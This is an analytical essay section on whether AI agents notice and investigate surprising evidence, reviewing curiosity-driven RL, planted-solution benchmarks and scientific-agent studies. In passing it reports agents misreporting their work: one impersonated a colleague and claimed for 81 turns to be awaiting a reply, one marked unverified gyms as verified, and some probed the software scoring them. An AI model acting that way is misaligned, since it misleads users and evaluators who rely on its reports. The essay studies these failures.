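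Developers train a language model to predict text by adjusting it to reduce the surprisal of each next piece of text. A model trained this way already provides a measure of how badly its predictions fail, so nobody has to build one in separately. This counts against the strictest reading of the claim that machines register surprise only if someone encodes it. But the software that runs the model doesn't normally use that measure when the model reads something improbable.

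### Curiosity and the noisy television

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a program for success, such as scoring points in a game. Some developers make a program act on its surprise by giving it a *curiosity reward*, a bonus for reaching situations that it predicted badly. As its predictions improve, familiar places stop producing the bonus, so the program has to explore new ones to keep receiving it.

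In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues trained agents using only this kind of reward in 54 environments, many of them video games. The agents often got better at the games even though the score played no part in their training. One reason is that losing sends the agent back to the start, which it can already predict.

However, a curiosity reward based on prediction error has a well-known flaw. Suppose a maze contains a television that shows a random digit whenever the agent presses a button. A new room might earn the agent 10 bits of surprisal on the first visit, 5 on the second and almost nothing by the tenth. The television earns it about 3.3 bits every time, because the digits cannot be predicted. An agent rewarded only for surprisal will therefore end up staying at the television. Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a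 noisy television in a maze, and the agents became much slower at learning to reach the goal.

One remedy is to reward Bayesian surprise, which is zero for noise that the agent already knows is random. Another is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making prediction errors. Children would face the same problem if they cared only about surprise. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* points out that they could get stuck on unlearnable things such as the pattern of raindrops. They seem to have some protection against this. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* describes a finding that infants of seven to eight months look more at moderately predictable sequences than at very predictable or very unpredictable ones.

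### Impossible videos

Psychologists' experiments with infants have inspired similar tests for machines. Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a Meta model trained on ordinary videos to predict abstract summaries of hidden parts rather than every pixel. They showed it pairs of closely matched videos, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible video, for instance, an object might vanish while behind a screen. They counted the model as correct if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video.

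V-JEPA was correct for 98% of the pairs in one collection, where guessing would give 50%, but for only 62% in a harder collection. It had learned to predict videos, without being taught physics or trained to detect impossible events. Its prediction errors grew when objects behaved in physically impossible ways.

This is good evidence that a machine can learn expectations about the physical world and that something measurable happens inside it when events violate them. But the researchers calculated and compared the errors, and the model did nothing in response. They also gave it a matched normal video for every strange one, whereas Fleming had no second plate that was identical except for the ring.

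### Searching for surprising hypotheses

A more ambitious system, described in *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), uses surprise to decide what to study next. It starts with a dataset but no research question. Language models propose a hypothesis, write a program to test it on the data, run the program and analyse the result. The system then measures how much the result changed a language model's estimate of how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

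To test whether a result is surprising, the system asks the model repeatedly whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before seeing the result and only 3 times out of 30 afterwards. The system starts its count with one "true" and one "false" already included, so the initial belief is 25/32, or 0.78. It then adds the new answers to the old ones, which gives 28/62, or 0.45. Because the belief has crossed 0.5, the result counts as surprising. If the model had answered "true" 9 times afterwards, the belief would have fallen only to 0.55, and the result would not have counted as surprising. The researchers later replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a graded one.

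The system works through 500 hypotheses for each dataset. It spends more time on lines of research that have already produced surprises, while still trying neglected ones. Across 21 datasets, it found 5% to 29% more surprising results than other search methods did with the same budget.

Agarwal and colleagues then checked whether the same hypotheses surprised people. They recruited people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject, and three of them judged each hypothesis. Of the hypotheses that the system found by Bayesian surprise, 67% also surprised people. When the researchers instead guided the search by asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, the figure was 11%. It was 15% when they asked the model whether a hypothesis was interesting, and 21% when they asked whether it was useful.

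The 67% figure can't be a simple average of the figures for judges with low, medium and high familiarity with the subject, which were 64%, 66% and 62%, though all of these are close to two-thirds. It also covers only the hypotheses that the system found, so it doesn't measure how many results in the same data would have surprised a person but were missed by the system.

The designers also added the calculation of belief, and without it the language model behaved quite differently. In one test, the model was 96% confident that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. The researchers gave it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, and its confidence fell to 51%, as if its earlier confidence had no effect. The system's formula gave 74%. That may not be right either, because equally strong facts on each side would cancel out and should leave the confidence at 96%.

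### Which steps the designers supplied

In each of these three kinds of system, the machine takes some of Fleming's four steps and people supply the rest:

| Step | V-JEPA | Agent with a curiosity reward | AutoDiscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting | Learned from videos | Learned while exploring | The language model's answers |
| Noticing | Researchers compare the errors | Designers' formula | Designers' formula |
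| Judging that it matters | Nobody does this | Designers' rule that error is good | Designers' rule that a change of belief is good |
| Investigating | Nobody does this | Agent explores further, with no hypothesis | Language models propose and test hypotheses |

Critics shouldn't dismiss a step merely because designers supplied it. Evolution presumably supplied an infant's tendency to stare at a toy that goes through a wall, and the infant still notices the toy. The more serious limitation is that the designers' rules are so simple. A ring of dissolved bacteria and a misprinted label on the same plate might be equally improbable, but only the ring is worth a month's work. The New Atlantis makes a similar point about common sense, using the example of a coffee mug. The mug's owner knows countless facts about it, but when a gust of wind comes through the window, the only one that matters is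 that the mug can hold down his papers. Surprisal would not pick out that fact, and Bayesian surprise would do so only if he already had the right hypotheses.

AutoDiscovery counts against Larson's second premise. Its language models produce hypotheses that nobody gave them and write programs to test them, although nobody wrote rules for thinking up the hypotheses. On one dataset, the researchers judged that about 98% of the tests were valid and that about the same share of the programs carried out the plan faithfully. They also admit that the models sometimes refer to variables that aren't in the data.

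AutoDiscovery's procedure differs somewhat from the inference that Peirce described. Peirce's reasoner starts from a surprising fact and looks for an explanation. AutoDiscovery starts from a hypothesis, tests it, and is rewarded if the result is surprising. Its instructions encourage experiments that are unrelated to the previous one. The infants lost interest in the toy once they had seen the hole in the wall, which explained the surprise, but AutoDiscovery gets no reward for finding an explanation. It also measures surprise only about hypotheses that it has already stated. If a dataset listed a patient as 200 years old, this would not affect the measure unless a hypothesis happened to depend on it.

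Larson is therefore right that these systems don't do everything Fleming did, but they are no evidence that a computer couldn't. The designers of all three also chose surprise as the thing to measure or reward. An agent that comes across an odd result while repairing a program is more like the radiologists, because it has been told to look for something else.

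## Whether AI agents notice and investigate surprises

An agent repairing a program receives error messages, file listings and test results, and any of them may contain something it wasn't looking for. Some researchers plant a surprise and see how the agent responds. Others read the records of agents at work and look for evidence the agents missed or ignored.

### Answers left in plain sight

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted something that ought to interest any agent, the complete answer to its task. They wanted to measure *environmental curiosity*, their term for the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations during a task. They used three existing benchmarks:

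- **Terminal-Bench:** jobs that an agent does by typing commands, such as processing data or administering a computer.
- **SWE-Bench Verified:** repairs to faults that people had reported in real software.
- **AppWorld:** everyday chores, such as managing emails and calendars, in simulated apps.

For the first two, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, they added a command to the list of available commands and described it as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

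The solution counted as discovered if its name or description appeared in the text that the agent received, and as used if the agent then typed any command that mentioned it, whether to read the file or run it. An agent could therefore "discover" the solution without noticing it, just as the radiologists could have the gorilla in front of them without noticing it.

Each agent tried every task ten times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the solution appeared and the percentage in which the agent used it:

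| Model | Terminal-Bench: appeared / used | SWE-Bench: appeared / used | AppWorld: appeared / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81 / 37 | 98 / 17 | 98 / 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 79 / 50 | 53 / 6 | 100 / 0.3 |
| Command A Reasoning, with extra training on terminal tasks | 80 / 50 | 94 / 15 | 91 / 6 |

In one AppWorld run, the agent had to message the user's friends and roommates who had no account with a payment app. It listed the available apps in its reasoning, including one called "solution", and went straight on to the phone commands.

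By ignoring the solution, gpt-oss-120b failed tasks it could have completed. It completed 56% of the Terminal-Bench tasks when the solution was in the folder, compared with 44.5% when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench, where it seldom used the solution, it gained only one percentage point.

The figures are higher when agents get several attempts. Engländer and colleagues calculated the chance that an agent would use the solution at least once in *k* attempts. If it used the solution in *c* of its *n* attempts at a task, that chance is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. An agent that used the solution in 2 of 10 attempts scores 20% for one attempt, 53% for three and 100% for ten.

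On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37% of single attempts, but it did so at least once in ten attempts on 82.5% of the tasks. On SWE-Bench, the corresponding figures were 17% and 67%. This looks like a capacity that the model has but exercises unreliably. If it had had the same 37% chance on every Terminal-Bench task, it would have used the solution at least once in ten attempts on 99% of them, so on some tasks it hardly ever used it. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once in ten attempts on only 5% of the tasks.

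However, using the solution doesn't prove that the agent noticed anything odd. The Terminal-Bench instructions told agents to investigate every file they found, so an agent may have opened solution.sh just because it was following them.

### What made agents more likely to look

Engländer and colleagues chose those instructions after trying several versions with gpt-oss-120b:

| Instructions | Runs in which the agent used the solution |
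|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 23% |
| Also explore the environment first | 29% |
| Also explore, and be curious | 30% |
| Also explore, and reflect after each step | 31% |
| Also explore, and investigate every file found | 37% |

So the agent already had a good deal of encouragement in the main comparison, where the figure was 37%. Even with an instruction that plainly covered the file, the agent left the file alone in more than half of the runs where the file appeared.

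More reasoning also helped on Terminal-Bench. Developers can set gpt-oss-120b to do a low, medium or high amount of reasoning before it acts. Among runs in which the solution appeared, the model used it in 18% at the low setting, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld the rate stayed near zero at every setting.

Giving agents another tool had the opposite effect. Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a tool for editing files. They did this on SWE-Bench with two harnesses, Terminus and SWE-agent:

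| Model and harness | Used the solution, command line only | Used the solution, with editing tool |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 16.0% | 8.4% |
| Command A trained on software repairs, Terminus | 21.5% | 19.0% |
| Command A trained on software repairs, SWE-agent | 11.1% | 5.4% |

They summarise this as the rate roughly doubling when the editing tool is removed, which is true of SWE-agent but not of Terminus. They suggest that an agent with an editing tool uses it straight away, whereas an agent without one has to look around first.

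Their claim that whatever makes agents more curious also makes them better at the ordinary benchmarks holds for the instructions but not for the tools. The version of the instructions that produced the most curiosity also raised success on the ordinary Terminal-Bench from 40% to 44.5%. The editing tool made agents less likely to use the planted solution, but raised gpt-oss-120b's success on the ordinary SWE-Bench from 6% to 51% with SWE-agent. An agent can evidently get better at its tasks while becoming less curious, so developers who train and equip agents only to succeed at benchmarks may not make them curious.

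The training data had some effect on how often agents used the planted solution. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of Command A on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the first copy completed more tasks at the first attempt (44% against 35%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Over ten attempts, the broadly trained copy completed slightly more tasks. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents learn from training examples to expect no surprises, because the tools in those examples nearly always return what the expert was looking for. They tried three kinds of training meant to produce curiosity, including one that removed files mid-task and later restored them, but none made agents use the solution more.

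A well-timed hint did make gpt-oss-120b more likely to use the solution on Terminal-Bench. When the solution first appeared, the researchers sent the agent a message asking whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task, and the rate of use rose from 37% to 53%. When they told the agent at the start to find the file and run it, the rate was 95%, so the model could use the solution once somebody drew its attention to it.

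### Whether the agents were declining to cheat

A student who finds the answer sheet on her desk may choose not to read it. If the agents made the same choice, their low scores would be evidence of honesty rather than of a lack of curiosity.

Engländer and colleagues considered a related possibility, that the agents suspected a trap. They took the runs in which the solution appeared but the agent didn't use it, and had GLM-4.7 read what the agent wrote in the three turns after each appearance. GLM-4.7 had to choose one of five labels:

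| Label | Share of these runs, across models and benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Never mentioned the solution | 50% to 99.6% |
| Mentioned it but planned nothing | 0.2% to 44.6% |
| Suspected a trap | 0% |
| Preferred its own approach | 0.2% to 4.9% |
| Planned to use it but didn't | 0% to 3.1% |

None of the labels covered concern about cheating. A judge that read "I shouldn't look at the answer" would probably have chosen "preferred its own approach", so agents rarely, if ever, said they were refusing for this reason. But an agent may also decline without saying why. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in about half of these runs and usually moved on without giving a reason. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what influenced it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added numbers showed.

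Changing the file's name gives better evidence. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers put the solution in README.md, the usual name for a file that newcomers should read first. Nobody would think it dishonest to open one. If agents had been avoiding the solution out of honesty, they should have opened this file much more often, but gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of runs, almost the same rate as before.

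So honesty probably doesn't explain the Terminal-Bench results. It may still explain the AppWorld results, where the command was described as giving away the whole answer and where agents used it least. A fairer test in AppWorld would plant something useful that no one could object to, such as a note that one of the user's contacts has changed her number.

The planted solution also differs from Fleming's plate because, although unexpected, it didn't contradict anything the agent believed. The experiment shows how often agents recognise an unexpected opportunity. An agent could be bad at this but good at noticing that a result can't be right.

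### Scientific agents and the evidence they collect

Scientific work gives an agent many chances to find out that it is wrong. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required following a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required working out something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a simulated solution. For that task, the agent had to add reagents and watch for colour changes, with only a limited amount of the sample.

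The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. They then analysed the reasoning in 626 of the records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, although it was also one of the models under test. It marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and judgement, and drew links between them, for example from a piece of evidence to the judgement that relied on it. The results sound damning:

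- 68% of records contained evidence that the agent collected and never used.
- 53% contained a hypothesis that the agent never tested.
- In 71%, the agent never revised a belief.
- In 26%, evidence against a hypothesis led the agent to revise it.

The 68% includes every record with at least one unused result, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored two-thirds of their evidence. An agent that overlooks 5% of its results has a 23% chance of overlooking at least one if it collects 5 results, and a 64% chance if it collects 20. An agent that runs more tests will therefore look worse on this measure than one that overlooks results at the same rate but runs fewer. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and made the most tool calls, had unused evidence in 81% of its records, while gpt-oss-120b had it in only 35%.

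The labelling may also inflate the figure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each record in short overlapping stretches, with instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of. If an agent used a result much later, or without saying so clearly, the model could miss the link and the evidence would count as ignored. Three experts reviewed 25 of the records and agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links they checked. This is better evidence that the links the model drew were correct than that it found every link.

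The 26% needs similar care because it is a share of all the records, not just those in which evidence went against a hypothesis. An agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise. The models also differed a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in 41% of its records and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 13% and 8%.

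Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason in the same way whatever the task, whereas a human practitioner would adapt. Yet unused evidence was less common in tasks that depended on testing hypotheses (60%) than in tasks that followed a procedure (82%), as one would hope. The comparison with people is also based on how scientists are supposed to work rather than on records of scientists doing these tasks, and a chemist might well record a reading that she never uses.

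Individual records are more convincing than the percentages. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its spectra and proposed an isopropyl ester. It simulated that compound's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real measurement showed three. It wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Soon afterwards it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, explaining that simulations can contain errors.

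The agent noticed that its expectation had failed and saw what this meant. It then rejected the data, one of the responses Chinn and Brewer found in human scientists. Simulations do contain errors, so the excuse wasn't absurd, but the agent didn't check it.

In another record, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file while setting up a simulation, which then failed several times. The agent did respond to the failures, but it eventually wrongly blamed the rate at which it was heating the material and never went back to its first mistake.

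The choice of harness made little difference in this study. In a statistical model of the agents' success, the harness accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation, and the language model's reasoning ability in the relevant field accounted for 41.4%. Ríos-García and colleagues gave their agents the same tools in both harnesses, so this result is consistent with the effect of the editing tool on SWE-Bench. They did not test more elaborate arrangements, such as having a second agent criticise the first.

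### Worlds with unfamiliar physics

The same habits might matter less in a stronger model. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, some of them newer, on a task that requires all four of Fleming's steps. The task uses 22 simulated worlds whose laws of motion differ from ours. In some, a force fades unusually quickly with distance, while in others it changes over time or comes from particles that the agent cannot see.

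An agent investigates a world by releasing particles and observing how they move. It can do this for up to 16 rounds, and may use a program to fit the numbers in any law it proposes. It must then explain the law in words and write code that predicts new movements. Another language model scores the explanation against criteria written by people. To pass, the agent needs a prediction error below 10% and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

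| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% |

Much of the evidence from the planted solutions and the scientific tasks comes from gpt-oss-120b, which passed none of these worlds. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 passed more than twenty times as many worlds as GPT-5.4. We therefore can't assume that rates measured on weaker models hold for stronger ones. Even Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came before the models that did so well on ARC-AGI-3.

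The successes are good evidence of capacity. In one world, a fixed particle attracts another, then repels it, then attracts it again, in a cycle of four time units. An agent that expects ordinary gravity will make wrong predictions and have to work out why. GPT-5.5 worked it out in at least one run. It identified the cycle, the strength of the force and how the force weakens with distance, and its code predicted the test movements almost perfectly. It can't have copied the answer from a textbook, though it could draw on textbook mathematics.

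Wiemann and colleagues also tested whether the agents benefited from choosing their own experiments, by making some agents work with randomly placed particles instead. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better when they chose their own experiments. The open models in the study did about equally well either way, so their investigations seem to have had little direction.

In some runs, the agents missed surprises or explained them away. In the world with the alternating force, one run of Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after two of its 16 rounds, before it had watched long enough to see anything surprising, and reported a steady force. In another world, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones. Neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 suggested hidden particles in any run. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, and attributed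 it to noise and the unpredictability of close encounters.

Fleming's colleagues responded to his plate in a similar way. The agent recorded the anomaly and even calculated its size, but decided that it didn't matter. Particles can behave erratically when they pass close to each other, and an agent that investigated every odd measurement would run out of rounds. But this agent could have used one round to repeat the measurement, and noise would not have produced the same excess again.

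To see how common such failures were, the researchers examined the 50 runs, across 11 of the worlds, in which these two models failed to predict the movements. In ten runs, the agent's main fault was failing to act on a contradiction it came across. More often, the agent drew the wrong conclusion from its data (15 runs) or had the right idea but wrote faulty code (16). These counts are rough because Claude Opus 4.7 classified the runs, including its own, and had to choose a single main fault for each.

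The instructions also warned the agents that the laws of physics in the simulated universe might differ from ours, and discovering those laws was the whole task. DiscoverPhysics therefore tests whether an agent can investigate surprises it has been told to expect. A model could do well on it and still do badly on the planted solutions, which test whether it will investigate surprises while busy with something else.

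### Records of failed runs

Agents doing ordinary tasks also come across evidence against their own beliefs, without any experimenter having planted it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined the records of 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together, mostly on questions that require searching for information. In each record, they looked for the mistake that led to the failure and for anything that contradicted it before the end. They found such evidence in 68 runs:

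| What happened to the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| An agent mentioned it but carried on | 19 |
| An agent received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
| No agent received it | 1 |

In one of the 19, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Wang and colleagues describe a more elaborate case from another collection. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some software. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner" instead of finding him, then sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. A person would surely have begun to wonder why Alex didn't answer.

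In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent or a piece of software flagged a problem, but no response completely removed the mistake. One of the systems has a coordinating agent that can detect when the others are stuck in a loop. It often did so and made a new plan, but the new plan was based on the same false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. Minsky had complained of much the same problem in the programs of his day.

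Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so agents may act on contrary evidence more often than the reported 7 times in 68. An agent that notices and corrects its mistake will often succeed, and the study would then exclude that run. Suppose that agents make a serious mistake in 1,000 runs, receive evidence against it every time, and correct it in 900. If those 900 runs succeed, a study of the other 100 would show no corrections, even though the agents corrected 90% of their mistakes. Researchers would have to examine successful runs as well to learn the true rate.

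The results also call for caution because Claude labelled the records, and Wang and colleagues give no figures for how often people would agree with its labels. The crucial observation is also easier to pick out in a finished record than during the work. In 16 of the runs, a content filter blocked the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed an answer that no agent had given. An agent in one of those runs might have used the evidence if it had been able to continue. The records come from collections published in 2025, so they describe older systems.

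The records do show that agents can have the evidence they need and still not use it, even when nobody planted it and using it couldn't count as cheating. This makes honesty a less likely explanation for the planted-solution results too.

### Research results and reported discoveries

Experts can also judge what an agent's investigation produced. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 investigated research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

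Two cases are too few to show how often agents overlook surprises, and a result can be unconvincing for many other reasons. But the pattern fits the experiments on scientific tasks, where agents carried out procedures more reliably than they interpreted the results.

AI agents sometimes investigate things nobody asked them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents being tested had tried to learn how the software scoring them worked.

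The most favourable evidence for AI agents comes from announcements of discoveries. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, how much of the credit Claude deserved. A research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

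The objection makes it harder to tell who took which of Fleming's steps, though it doesn't show that Claude contributed nothing. If the group had already noticed something odd about the system and asked Claude to explain it, then people took the first steps, noticing the oddity and judging that it mattered, and Claude helped investigate. If Claude picked out an oddity that the group had overlooked in its own data, then Claude did what agents in the experiments often failed to do. The discovery would be equally valuable either way, but only the second case would be evidence that Claude can notice a surprise without help.

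A dated record of what the group told Claude and what Claude replied could settle the matter. Even then, one discovery would show only that Claude had the capacity. Companies announce the runs in which a model finds something, and have no reason to announce those in which it got an odd result and did not investigate it. Their announcements favor successes, while Wang and colleagues collected failures, so we can't use either to estimate how often agents investigate the surprises they encounter.
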